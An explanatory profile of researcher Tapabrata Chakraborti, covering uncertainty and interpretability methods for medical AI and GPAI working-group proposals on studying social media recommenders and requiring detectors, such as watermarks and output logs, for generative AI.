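# Tapabrata Chakraborti on recommender transparency and the detection of AI-generated content

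## Tapabrata Chakraborti's research on medical AI and role in the GPAI working group

Tapabrata Chakraborti is a machine learning researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for AI, and at University College London (UCL). Most of Chakraborti's recent work is on AI for medicine. Chakraborti has also co-written policy proposals with a working group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body. The proposals concern how social media feeds affect their users and whether a given text, picture or recording came from an AI model, both of which are hard for the public to find out.

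Chakraborti has a doctorate in computer science, according to the University of Warwick's one-slide biography, *Dr Tapabrata (Rohan) Chakraborty*, and then held a postdoctoral post at Oxford's Big Data Institute from 2019 to 2022. The University of Oxford's profile page, *Tapabrata (Rohan) Chakraborty PhD*, lists three current positions: theme lead in frontier AI assurance at the Turing Institute (assurance means producing evidence that a system is fit for its use), principal research fellow at UCL, and fellow of Linacre College, Oxford. Both universities use the surname "Chakraborty" and add the name Rohan, while the publications use "Chakraborti". The CSAuthors bibliography *Tapabrata Chakraborti* lists at least 64 publications between 2014 and 2025. Some of the older ones are about telling apart species of birds and butterflies in photographs, a problem similar to telling apart skin lesions.

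Chakraborti leads TRAIL, a lab shared by the Turing Institute and UCL. The name stands for "Transparent and Reliable AI Lab" at Oxford and "Transparent and Responsible AI Lab" at Warwick. The lab builds multimodal medical models, which combine data such as tissue images and gene measurements. It has funding from the drug company Roche and from Google Health.

### Conformal prediction

A diagnostic model can be right nine times in ten, yet its prediction for a particular patient can be little better than a guess. Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, argued that medical tools should report the uncertainty of each patient's prediction. They favour conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and fixes in advance how often the set may omit the correct one. Chakraborti,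 Banerji and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence*, explain how the method works and where it falls short.

Suppose a hospital has a model that sorts skin lesions into eight diagnoses, and accepts a 10% error rate. It takes 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses that the model never met in training. These are the calibration cases. For each one it computes a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A score near 0 means the model was confident and right, and a score near 1 means it gave the truth almost no chance. The hospital then sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as its threshold. (In general, with n calibration cases and error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.)

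Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and, for a new patient, the model gives melanoma a probability of 0.55, an ordinary mole 0.30 and basal cell carcinoma 0.10, with the remaining 0.05 spread over the other five diagnoses. The scores for the first three are 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90. The set includes every diagnosis that scores at or below the threshold, so the doctor sees "melanoma or mole" instead of just "melanoma".

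The 90% figure comes from counting. If the new patient is the same sort of case as the other 99, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to land at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are at or below the threshold. Even a bad model reaches 90%, by returning long and useless sets. The argument does require exchangeability, meaning that the cases could have come in any order without changing the statistics. Patients from another population, or photographs from a different camera, can break that condition.

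The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. If the sets contain the truth for 95% of patients in a group that makes up 80% of the clinic, and for 70% of everyone else, the overall rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The hospital meets its 90% guarantee, but a fifth of its patients face a 30% error rate, three times the advertised 10%. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that groups with few calibration cases are the most likely to have these higher error rates. The standard remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but then each threshold rests on less data. At a 10% error rate, a group needs at least nine calibration cases for the formula to yield a threshold. A guarantee for each individual is impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

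### Three studies: skin, mouth and tumour tissue

Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, used the method to look for unequal treatment in skin diagnosis. They used two public collections, one with 23,254 images in eight classes, mostly from white patients, and the other with 12,209 images in twelve classes from Asian patients. A Google model pretrained on skin images turned each image into a list of numbers, and a small classifier made the diagnosis from those numbers. During training, they showed the classifier more examples of the diseases it was getting wrong. It reached 70.3% accuracy on the first collection and 68.8% on the second.

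At 80% coverage, most sets in the first collection held one or two labels. The correct diagnosis was among the two most likely labels in 80 to 100% of cases across the age bands, for both men and women, and in roughly 70 to 90% for the Asian collection. These results are encouraging but weak evidence of fairness. The Asian collection has no data on age or sex. Comparing ethnic groups means comparing two datasets with different diseases and different kinds of photograph, so a gap between them could come from ethnicity, the diseases or the photographs. Averages can also hide poor results on individual diseases. A classifier that the team trained on both collections together scored 72.5% overall on the mostly white one, but 20.6% on squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

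In a later study, *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) show the problem with the average guarantee. They used photographs of the mouth showing 748 benign lesions, 1,393 "potentially malignant disorders" that lie between benign and cancerous, and only 129 cancers. They too aimed for 80% coverage. When they trained on real images alone, the sets met the guarantee by containing the true label for 84% of the 600 test images. But for the 34 cancers among those images, the figure was only 44%, with the correct label missing in 19 cases.

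The team added 750 synthetic cancer images, made with Google's image generator Nano Banana 2, to the training data. Coverage for cancer rose to 76%, but this was measured on a different test set, with 84 cancers, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier figure. The standard solution would be to calibrate cancers separately, but a collection with only 129 cancers leaves few for calibration.

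Ghosh and colleagues' main contribution is a rule for turning a set of possible diagnoses back into one, because a screening clinic has to decide where to send each patient. When the model's first choice is the in-between class and the set also contains another label, the rule drops the in-between label and picks the likeliest of the rest. This raised the number of cancers classified correctly from 54 to 69 out of 84, and accuracy on benign lesions from 57% to 70%. However, 17 of the 368 in-between cases went from right to wrong. Eleven of them moved to "cancer", which means an unnecessary check for the patient. The other six moved to "benign", which should worry a clinic because those patients might go without follow-up. Ghosh and colleagues also state that the formal guarantee covers the ordinary sets but not the reassigned diagnoses.

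*Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence about the six cases should read "The six that moved to 'benign' are the more worrying ones, since those patients might go without follow-up."*

The third study, *Generating crossmodal gene expression from cancer histopathology improves multimodal AI predictions* (Dey, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), presents PathGen, a model that estimates gene activity from the stained tissue slides that pathologists already examine. Tests of gene activity can make a cancer prognosis more precise, but they are expensive, and public health systems order few of them. PathGen starts from random noise and removes it over 1,000 steps, guided by the slide, until a pattern of activity for several thousand genes remains. The team used public data on glioma, a brain tumour, and on kidney cancer. The generated values correlated with the real ones at 0.71 and 0.72. A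 second model then predicted tumour grade and survival. On both measures below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients.

| Task | Slides alone | With generated gene data | With real gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma, grade | 0.823 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Glioma, survival | 0.842 | 0.861 | 0.866 |
| Kidney cancer, grade | 0.714 | 0.773 | 0.778 |
| Kidney cancer, survival | 0.671 | 0.681 | 0.697 |

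Dey and colleagues found no significant difference between generated and real gene data, but with only 75 glioma patients and 46 kidney patients in the test sets, they could easily have missed a real difference. PathGen generates the values from the slide alone, so they cannot contain any information about a patient that the slide lacks. The gain must come from what the model learned in training about which visible features accompany which gene activity. Dey and colleagues suggest that PathGen could help choose which patients should have the tests, but they do not offer it as a replacement for them.

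### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A conformal set shows the doctor how uncertain the model's prediction is, but not why the model favours one diagnosis over another. To provide that explanation, Chakraborti and several co-authors have backed concept bottleneck models, which work in two stages. The first stage scores a fixed list of concepts that doctors already use, such as tumour stage or grade. The second predicts the outcome from those scores alone.

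*Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a hospital meeting where specialists who cannot read each other's raw data argue in terms they all understand. If the model has the wrong tumour stage, the team can see the error, correct it and get a new recommendation. A heat map of important pixels, the more familiar kind of explanation, is much less useful to them because a dermatologist who sees a highlighted mole still cannot tell whether those pixels mean anything medically. The comment links the idea to the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

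All this assumes that a score labelled "grade" measures only grade. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) study what happens when such scores also carry other information. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but spread is not on the list of concepts. Since training rewards good recommendations, the model may learn to encode spread in the grade score, for instance by scoring a high-grade tumour at 0.91 if it has not spread and 0.97 if it has. The doctor reads both scores as "high grade", although the second stage treats them differently. A doctor who corrects the grade also erases the information about spread, so the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to grade.

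This is leakage, and Parisini and colleagues measure it with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing tells you about another. They compare how much the model's concept scores tell you about the outcome with how much the true concept labels do, and count any excess in the scores as leakage. A second measure makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. Both measures predicted better than earlier ones how models would behave when someone corrected their concepts. Training the two stages separately and passing only yes-or-no answers from the first to the second prevents leakage, but the model usually loses some accuracy.

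Researchers disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model often needs some leakage to be both accurate and open to correction. On this view, the evidence that leakage makes models harder to interpret is often inconclusive. The biopsy example supports both sides, because the missing concept causes the model to leak but would also make a model that cannot leak give worse advice. The models that Banerji and colleagues describe in their *Nature* comment may offer a solution. They have a separate place for "unknown concepts", so the extra information stays available and the doctor can see how heavily a prediction relies on it.

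### From the dataset to the clinic

The skin, mouth and tissue studies all tested their tools on stored images with known answers. Doctors didn't use the tools to make decisions or change any patient's care, so the results cannot show that anyone would live longer or avoid a needless biopsy. Dey and colleagues say that using PathGen to choose patients for gene tests would need its own clinical validation, including how those patients respond to treatment. The wider field is in a similar position. The review *Multimodal artificial intelligence and machine learning in oncology* classes an earlier model that combined slides and gene data for the same two kinds of cancer as "research-stage", with little testing on outside or future patients.

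*Clinicians must participate in the development of multimodal AI* (Banerji, Shah and colleagues, 2025), on which Chakraborti is fourth of seven authors, attributes part of this gap to how developers work. It cites a systematic review of AI tools whose makers sought clinicians' input. Of the studies reviewed, 82% involved clinicians at deployment, but only 22% did so throughout development. Because the review covered only projects that consulted clinicians, clinician involvement across the whole field is probably lower.

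Their best argument is that a model trained on patients with complete records may be wrong about patients who needed fewer tests. Doctors order tests one at a time and use each result to decide whether the next is worth the risk and cost. Of two patients who have lost weight, one may have been exercising more and go home after a conversation, while the other has cancer and gets blood tests, scans, a biopsy and a gene test. Complete records therefore come mostly from patients like the second. A clinician would spot this problem at the start of a project, when there is still time to address it.

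### The GPAI project on social media

GPAI brings governments and outside experts together to work on AI policy, and is now part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its Responsible AI Working Group supported the Responsible AI for Social Media Governance project. The project began with recommender systems, the software that learns from what each user engaged with before to choose and order the items in their feed. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) compare such a system to a personal newspaper editor. They worry that it may steer people towards harmful content, and note that the public knows very little about whether it does. They proposed studying the effects from inside the companies. The group later turned to generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, and called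 for tools that detect their output.

Chakraborti took part in the GPAI working group as an invited expert on responsible AI. The research on medical AI is somewhat relevant here because a detector of AI-generated text, like a diagnostic model, can have a low average error rate and still be wrong far more often for one group of people than another.

It is hard to say how much of the policy work reflects Chakraborti's own opinions. Chakraborti is the third listed author in 2022, fourth in 2023 and sixth in 2024, which does not suggest a lead role, though author order is a rough guide at best. Signing a joint paper normally means accepting its conclusions, but a co-author may have argued for something weaker or stronger, so the proposals are best read as the group's. We can learn more about Chakraborti individually from the medical papers, because Chakraborti is the corresponding author of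 the skin and PathGen studies and first author of the 2025 article on uncertainty.

The closest thing to a personal position is the University of Oxford profile's description of Chakraborti as an advocate of AI policy that is "safe, yet industry friendly". The phrase is more a slogan than an argument, but other details in the profile fit it. Chakraborti co-founded the Social Data Science Alliance, which helps businesses comply with the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Google Health also helps to fund Chakraborti's lab, and the group's proposals would place new duties on Google because it owns YouTube and builds generative models.

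## The proposal to study recommender systems from inside social media companies

Users can only click on, share or comment on items a recommender system has chosen for them, so its past choices shape the data it learns from next. In the group's first report, *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) argued that this feedback loop could push people into pockets of content they would not otherwise have reached.

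Suppose a feed starts as half cooking and half politics, and the user clicks on 10% of the cooking items and 12% of the political ones. The system then sets each topic's share of the feed to match its share of the clicks. After one update politics makes up 55% of the feed, and after ten it makes up 86%, although the user's tastes have not changed. Each update multiplies the ratio of politics to cooking by 1.2, and 1.2 to the tenth power is about 6.2. Real recommenders are far more complicated, and companies can add variety.

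Earlier research had found that people are somewhat more inclined to share political messages that express moral emotion, attack the other side or contain falsehoods. The group worried that the loop might magnify such slight preferences for harmful content and push some users towards violent extremism. The group called this a "prima facie" concern, meaning a reason to investigate.

### Why the group distrusted outside methods

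Most published research on the question came from people with no access to the platforms' systems, and their results conflicted. Knott and colleagues thought some of the results conflicted because a recommender can have different effects in different countries and years. They also found flaws in each of the research methods.

Some researchers compare whole populations. Boxell and colleagues found that political polarisation in the United States between 1996 and 2016 grew most among people over 65, who used social media less than younger people did. That suggests social media was not the main cause. But older people tend to be more trusting of what they read online, so the same exposure might affect them more. Researchers can't easily rule out every such difference in a population study.

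Others use the data that platforms make public. Ledwich and Zaitsev looked at recommendations among 800 political and cultural YouTube channels and found no drift from moderate channels to extreme ones. However, YouTube's interface gave them the recommendations for an anonymous viewer with no history, so their study left out the personalisation that the group was worried about. Robot accounts that follow recommended links have a similar problem, since they have little viewing history and don't behave like people.

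Experiments on volunteers come closer to a proper test. Wolfowicz and colleagues asked young adults in East Jerusalem to join Twitter for four months. They told a randomly chosen half to sign up without revealing their existing contacts, so that the recommender knew less about them. They found no overall difference in radicalisation between the two groups, though the effect seemed to depend on whether a person's social network was inward-looking or outward-looking. The sample was small and perhaps unrepresentative, and the researchers could not be sure that everyone followed the instructions. Studies that log volunteers' browsing also have a sampling problem, because people drifting towards extremism may be the least willing to share their data.

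A company can avoid most of these problems with an A-B test, in which it changes the feed for randomly chosen sets of users, so nobody has to follow instructions. The sets can contain millions of ordinary users, and the version of the recommender is the only systematic difference between them. Companies already run such tests, largely to find out which version keeps people on the platform. The group wanted them to use the same testing systems to look for harm.

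### Twitter's experiment

The group's model was a study that Twitter published in 2021. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed with the newest first. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, compared these users with another 4% who had the personalised feed. There were 11,617,373 people in the first group and 46,470,596 in the second, according to The Conversation's *Twitter’s algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. (The group's 2022 report puts the second group at 5% of users, which is actually the share of both groups together.)

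Huszár and colleagues compared the share of users that a set of posts reached on the personalised feed with the share it reached on the chronological feed. Suppose a country has 400,000 users in the personalised group and 100,000 in the chronological group. If 20,000 of the first and 2,500 of the second see at least one post from a party, the party reaches 5% of the personalised group and 2.5% of the chronological group. The first share is twice the second, so the party's amplification is 100%. Amplification of 0% means that the party reaches the same share of both groups.

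They applied this to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, using data from April to August 2020. The personalised feed amplified every major party, some by more than 200%. In six of the countries, it amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). The difference in Germany was not statistically significant.

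The right-wing advantage disappeared when Huszár and colleagues scored each politician separately. Both results can be true because politicians in a party share some of their audience. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and each politician reaches 10 different people on the chronological feed, so each party reaches 20. Personalisation then doubles each politician's audience to 20. If one party's politicians now reach the same 20 people, the party still reaches 20 and its amplification is 0%. If the other party's politicians reach different people, that party reaches 40 and its amplification is 100%. A party's score therefore depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap, as well as on how much the feed amplifies each politician.

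The evidence on extremism was weaker. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones in the same country. For US news, Huszár and colleagues reported that the feed favoured partisan sources over centrist ones under one set of bias ratings, but under another set it amplified the partisan left least, at 10.5%. The group replied that extreme parties still got some amplification, and that an average over millions of users could hide a small minority moving towards extremes. Such a shift is possible, but the study gives no evidence of it. The study also measured only what people saw, so it cannot show whether anyone's views changed.

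Huszár and colleagues were more careful than the group, which described the study as providing findings about causal effects. They said that they could not give unbiased causal estimates and had probably understated the effect, because users on the chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through the personalised one. Twitter had also used the experiment to improve its ranking, so the personalised feed kept changing. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes an argument, made by former Twitter scientists among others, that an algorithm's effects are hard to isolate because it learns from users' own preferences. Even so, with random groups this large, it would be hard to explain away the basic result that personalisation greatly increased how much political content people saw.

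### The fact-finding study

The group proposed that outside researchers and company staff run these "fact-finding studies" together. It chose terrorist and violent extremist content as the first subject, partly because companies and governments were already cooperating on it. The 2021 report outlined a plan for a case study of users in New Zealand, and the 2022 report extended the idea to other countries.

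In the design phase, outside researchers would sign a non-disclosure agreement and settle the question, method and cost with the company's engineers. Company lawyers would check the plan for risks to users' privacy and trade secrets, and managers would approve it. The researchers and the company would then register the method and hypothesis before the study began, so that the company could not report only the results it liked.

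During the implementation phase, "embedded" researchers would work inside the company to check that the study followed the plan. They could compare versions of the recommender in a live test or reanalyse the records of an old one. Platforms delete terrorist content as soon as they identify it, so researchers might find almost none in a live test. Old records may show who saw or shared an item before anyone recognised it as terrorist content.

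The reports suggest two kinds of measure. "Endpoint" measures count searches for terrorist content and engagement with it, while "pathway" measures count engagement with related material, such as hate speech or posts the platform classifies as borderline. Pathway measures give researchers far more data but are harder to interpret, since most people who share a hateful post will never support terrorism.

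Finally, the two sides would publish a scientific paper in a form they had agreed on during the design phase. It would report averages over large groups so that individual users couldn't be identified, and describe the recommender's effects without revealing its code. These safeguards deal fairly well with the risks of publication, but they don't stop a company from refusing an awkward question at the start.

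### Twitter's offer and the Christchurch Call

The New Zealand government introduced the group to Twitter, and after several meetings the company informally offered to run the study using the same method as Huszár and colleagues. Twitter wanted to combine the study with a trial of software from OpenMined, an open-source community whose tools let outsiders query a dataset without receiving a copy. The group was willing but did not want to wait for the software, because Twitter had done its earlier study without it. These first talks about using OpenMined's tools did not continue.

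A larger version of the plan appeared in September 2022 at a summit of the Christchurch Call, which New Zealand and France had launched after a terrorist livestreamed his attack on two mosques in 2019. New Zealand, the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined announced an initiative to build tools for independent research on algorithms. As the group's 2022 report was going to press, news broke that Elon Musk was buying Twitter, and the group noted that this made the initiative's future uncertain.

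The proposal also went to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an organisation founded by technology companies. One of its working groups adopted the fact-finding study as a possible pilot and recommended meetings with individual companies. As of November 2022, the group knew of no planned meetings. The project's web page later said that attempts to run a pilot had "manifested some challenges" and that Knott and colleagues would instead work with European Union bodies. The page lists reports but no completed pilot.

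### Consent, privacy and relying on companies

Users of a platform agree to experiments in its terms of service, usually without noticing. The 2022 report leaned towards treating that as enough, at least when researchers reanalyse a test that the company ran for its own purposes. Twitter's lawyers had taken this view of Huszár and colleagues' study because the company had created the two groups to improve its product. This is weak consent, particularly for research on terrorism, and the group behind the report acknowledged that the issue needed more discussion.

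Companies and citizens' groups worried about privacy, less because of the published results than because of what embedded researchers might see. The group proposed to address this with non-disclosure agreements and tools like OpenMined's, but thought some outsiders would always need access to check the work.

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, and several colleagues objected to the focus on harm. They argued that recommenders also have benefits and that there is often no neutral alternative to compare them with, since a chronological feed, for example, would make no sense on YouTube. The group replied that no speed limit is neutral either, but governments still need accident figures to choose one. They added that they only wanted to measure effects and were not proposing to ban algorithms that amplify harmful content. The reply is a good one, and Stray later co-wrote the group's 2024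 brief.

The plan's dependence on company goodwill was harder to defend, as the failure to start a pilot showed. The group argued that voluntary pilots could show lawmakers what to require, and suggested that an independent regulator should eventually coordinate them, but a company that expects embarrassing results still has a strong reason to delay.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act reduces this dependence. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube, as Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regulating high-reach AI*. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data to study "systemic risks" to society. If the regulator approves the researchers, it sends the company a request, and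 the company can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets.

In 2022, the group thought the law would probably let regulators obtain the results of tests a company had already run, but might not let them order new ones. While the European Commission was drafting the detailed rules, the group asked it to go further. In *How the DSA can enable a public science* (2024), Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, including Chakraborti, proposed that outside researchers be allowed to run their own A-B tests on platforms. As an example, they cited an Instagram test in which hiding the number of "likes" on posts lowered a score for negative social comparison by 2%.

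Knott and colleagues modelled the safeguards on medical trials. Reviewers would choose a limited number of proposals on scientific and ethical grounds. Researchers would try each test on a simulated platform where one existed, then on company staff, and only then on the public. Users would also have to give explicit consent, a stricter position than in 2022. Requiring consent is fairer to users, but it removes one of the method's advantages because the participants are volunteers again. Random assignment would still give a sound comparison among those volunteers, but the result might not hold for everyone else. Reanalysing old tests avoids this problem, and they also wanted researchers to be able to do that.

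The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and they took effect that October. They list the results of A-B tests among the data that researchers can request, but they don't give researchers the right to run new tests, so the group got the less ambitious half of what it had asked for.

Researchers may also struggle to use the access they have. They must show that the data they want are "necessary and proportionate" to their project, and *Seeing in the dark* (2026) argues that this is difficult when they know so little about what platforms hold. Columbia World Projects (2025) warned that the basic infrastructure and standards for sharing data were still missing. The Commission has begun to enforce at least the part of Article 40 that covers public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

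The Social Data Science Alliance, which Chakraborti co-founded, works on this problem from the researchers' side. *What scientific research programme does DSA Article 40 enable?*, a seminar abstract by Knott, Grabowicz and colleagues, describes it as a body that helps coordinate studies under the Act, with 79 individual members. For its first project, the Alliance asked them what they most wanted to find out, and they suggested well over a hundred questions. Many were about how platforms classify users and content. Researchers often need those definitions to write a precise request, and Knott and colleagues leave open whether platforms should have to publish them.

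### Experiments without the companies' help

Since the group's first reports, researchers have found ways to run randomised experiments on real feeds without a platform's cooperation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used a setting that let X users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these, 4,965 completed the study. Among those whose browsers the team could check, 89% were using the assigned feed.

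Among participants who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively, than those who did not switch. Their party loyalties and hostility towards the other party did not change measurably. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no significant change in political attitudes. The likely reason, Gauthier and colleagues found, is that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

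This result also matters for studies done inside companies. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one and found no effect on political attitudes. The group had called for this kind of collaboration, though on a different subject. But if an algorithm's influence continues after it is switched off, switching it off will not reveal that influence, even when researchers have access to the company's systems.

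Another team used a browser extension to move posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. Seeing fewer posts with antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility made people feel less negative about the other party, and seeing more had the opposite effect. The change was about as large as the US normally sees in three years, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) reports an experiment directly relevant to the group's concern about small biases. It compared tweets selected by Twitter's engagement ranking with those in a chronological feed. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents.

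The 2021 report's claim that no outside method could properly test for causes is therefore out of date. For political attitudes, outsiders may even have an advantage, since they can ask people what they think, whereas the fact-finding study would have to infer it from clicks. Companies still have much larger samples. Only about 1,200 of Gauthier and colleagues' participants started on the chronological feed, so the plausible range for the 7.4-point effect runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (2023) gives an even less precise result for 51 far-left volunteers, whose far-left friends Twitter amplified by between 5% and 43%. Outsiders also depend on what a platform lets users change. Twitter kept millions of people away from personalised ranking for years, which outsiders could not have done.

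Sample size matters most for violent extremism, the subject the group chose. If one user in 10,000 ever engages with terrorist content, a study as large as Gauthier and colleagues' would probably include one such person or none, while Twitter's personalised group would include about 4,600. Once a platform has deleted the content, the platform's records may be the only way to find out who saw it.

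## The proposal that generative AI models be released only with a detector

The group next proposed a legal requirement instead of relying on companies' goodwill. In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argued that anyone who builds a generative model for public use should have to demonstrate a reliable detector for its output before releasing the model. The builder would then have to offer the detector free to the public. A reader could upload an essay or a picture and find out whether that model had produced all or part of it. The twelve authors included Chakraborti and the prominent AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

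The rule would exempt simple tools such as spell checkers, and models whose output never leaves one client company. A business that builds an app on someone else's model would not have to provide a detector either, because the original model's detector would also work on the app's output. This would keep the number of regulated organisations small. The group left open whether the rule should apply to models already on the market.

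### Why the duty would fall on the builder

People judge content partly by its origin. A teacher marking an essay wants to know how much the student learned from writing it, and a patient reading a doctor's advice wants to know how carefully the doctor checked it. If an AI wrote the text, it may still be good, but the reader has different questions about it.

Labels answer those questions only if the people who pass on the content are honest. A chatbot can identify itself to its user, who can then paste its answer into an email without mentioning the chatbot. The European Union's draft AI Act already required people who spread deepfakes to label them. Knott and colleagues welcomed that but thought readers also needed a way to check for themselves.

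The group expected detectors that look only at the content to get worse as models produced more humanlike text and more realistic pictures. A builder can avoid this problem by hiding a watermark in the output or keeping a record of it. Outsiders can do neither, so the group proposed that the builder be responsible for providing a detector. In the 2024 talk *New provisions and methods for detecting AI-generated content*, Knott added that only the builder sees users' prompts, and so can tell a document the model wrote from one it merely corrected.

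The prediction about content-only detectors is the least certain part of the argument. Companies train chatbots to be useful, which is not quite the same as sounding human, and their output can still be recognisable. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) acknowledges that AI models overuse certain words and sentence patterns, which commercial detectors look for. But a user can ask for a different style, so these patterns are a poor basis for a legal guarantee.

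### The July report and the GPT-2 precedent

The group's earlier paper, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, July 2023), applied the rule only to new models that advanced the state of the art. The October paper extended the rule to public models in general and suggested that realism should matter more than complexity, since developers can train small models to imitate large ones.

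The justification changed too. In July the group gave practical reasons for detection but also relied on a general right to know whether a person or a machine produced a text. In October it put more weight on the needs of particular readers and compared the rule to food labelling. Shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but the law requires labels where the need justifies the expense. This argument is easier to defend than a new right, but it makes the case for the rule depend more on how well detectors work.

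The July report used OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, an early text model, as a precedent. OpenAI was worried about misuse, so it released a restricted version in February, a larger one in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it studied the risks with outside partners, and much of that work was about detection. People were bad at recognising GPT-2's writing. Classifiers did better, with about 95% accuracy on texts of around 200 words, but their accuracy fell as low as 74% when researchers had adapted the full model to a particular subject.

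Knott and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI never made a reliable detector a condition of release, and that the company was unsure whether detection would remain possible. GPT-2 therefore shows that a company can hold back a model while it studies detection, but not that the detector was good enough. With 95% accuracy, the detector gets one text in 20 wrong. It also worked from the text alone, the approach the group expected to fail.

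### How watermarks work

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Adobe describes a watermark, proposed by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, that sorts the possible next tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list before each choice. The lists look random and keep changing, and the model is more likely to choose green tokens. According to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), a secret key combines with the recent text to determine which words count as matches. A detector with the same key can count the matches later.

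Suppose half of all words count as green by chance. A person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7. A passage with 140 green words is therefore (140 − 100)/√50 ≈ 5.7 standard deviations above what chance predicts. Fewer than one human passage in ten million would score that high. If rewording brings the count down to 110, the score falls to about 1.4 standard deviations. Roughly one human passage in eleven would score that high, so the detector can't reasonably flag it.

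A little rewording is enough to do this, because changing one word also affects the lists for the words after it. Suppose each list depends on the previous four words, and someone replaces a quarter of the words at random. The chance that a word and its four predecessors all stay the same is 0.75^5, or about 24%. The surplus of 40 green words therefore shrinks to about 10, which gives the 110 above.

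Longer texts are harder to disguise. The same editing would leave an 800-word passage with about 440 green words, compared with the 400 expected by chance, so z = 40/√200 ≈ 2.8. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts has a threshold of about 2.3, so it would flag this passage.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a related method from Google DeepMind. When "overcast" and "grey" would both fit a sentence, a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, the key and the last few words determine that number, and a detector can check whether the word choices fit the key. Google DeepMind found no significant difference in users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers. Anthropic says the method works less well on short texts, factual statements and code, where the model has fewer choices of wording.

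### Log-based detection

In the October paper, the group said more attention should go to another method, in which the company would keep a private log of everything its model produced and the detector would search the log for matches, as a plagiarism checker does. The group cited Krishna and colleagues, who had demonstrated the method for text and found it more resistant to paraphrasing than watermarks, because a search for similar meaning can still find a passage after someone has changed the words. The leading AI companies also have plenty of expertise in search.

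Neither 2023 paper estimated the costs. Storage looks manageable for text. A service that generates a billion answers a day, at 2,000 characters each, would have to store about 2 terabytes a day, or 730 a year, plus a search index. Video would need far more storage.

Privacy is a bigger problem. The log would contain the model's answers to people's medical and legal questions, and the company couldn't delete a conversation without losing the ability to detect text from it. Outsiders might also use the detector to test guesses about what other people had generated. Limits on the number of searches, which the July report suggested for detectors in general, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

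Logs can also be misleading when people use a model for proofreading. If the model changes only a few commas, a watermark is barely detectable, but the log would contain the whole corrected essay. The company would have to check the prompt to see that a person had written the essay.

### Combining many companies' detectors

A reader who finds a suspicious text usually doesn't know which model might have produced it. The group therefore wanted a single tool that would send the text to the detectors for all the widely used models and combine their results. A company, a non-profit organisation or an international regulator could run it. For a short text, the tool would give the probability that it was AI-generated, or no result if there was too little evidence. For a longer one, it could mark the passages that a model had probably written. It would classify a document with a few scattered AI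 suggestions as human-written, and one full of them as AI-generated.

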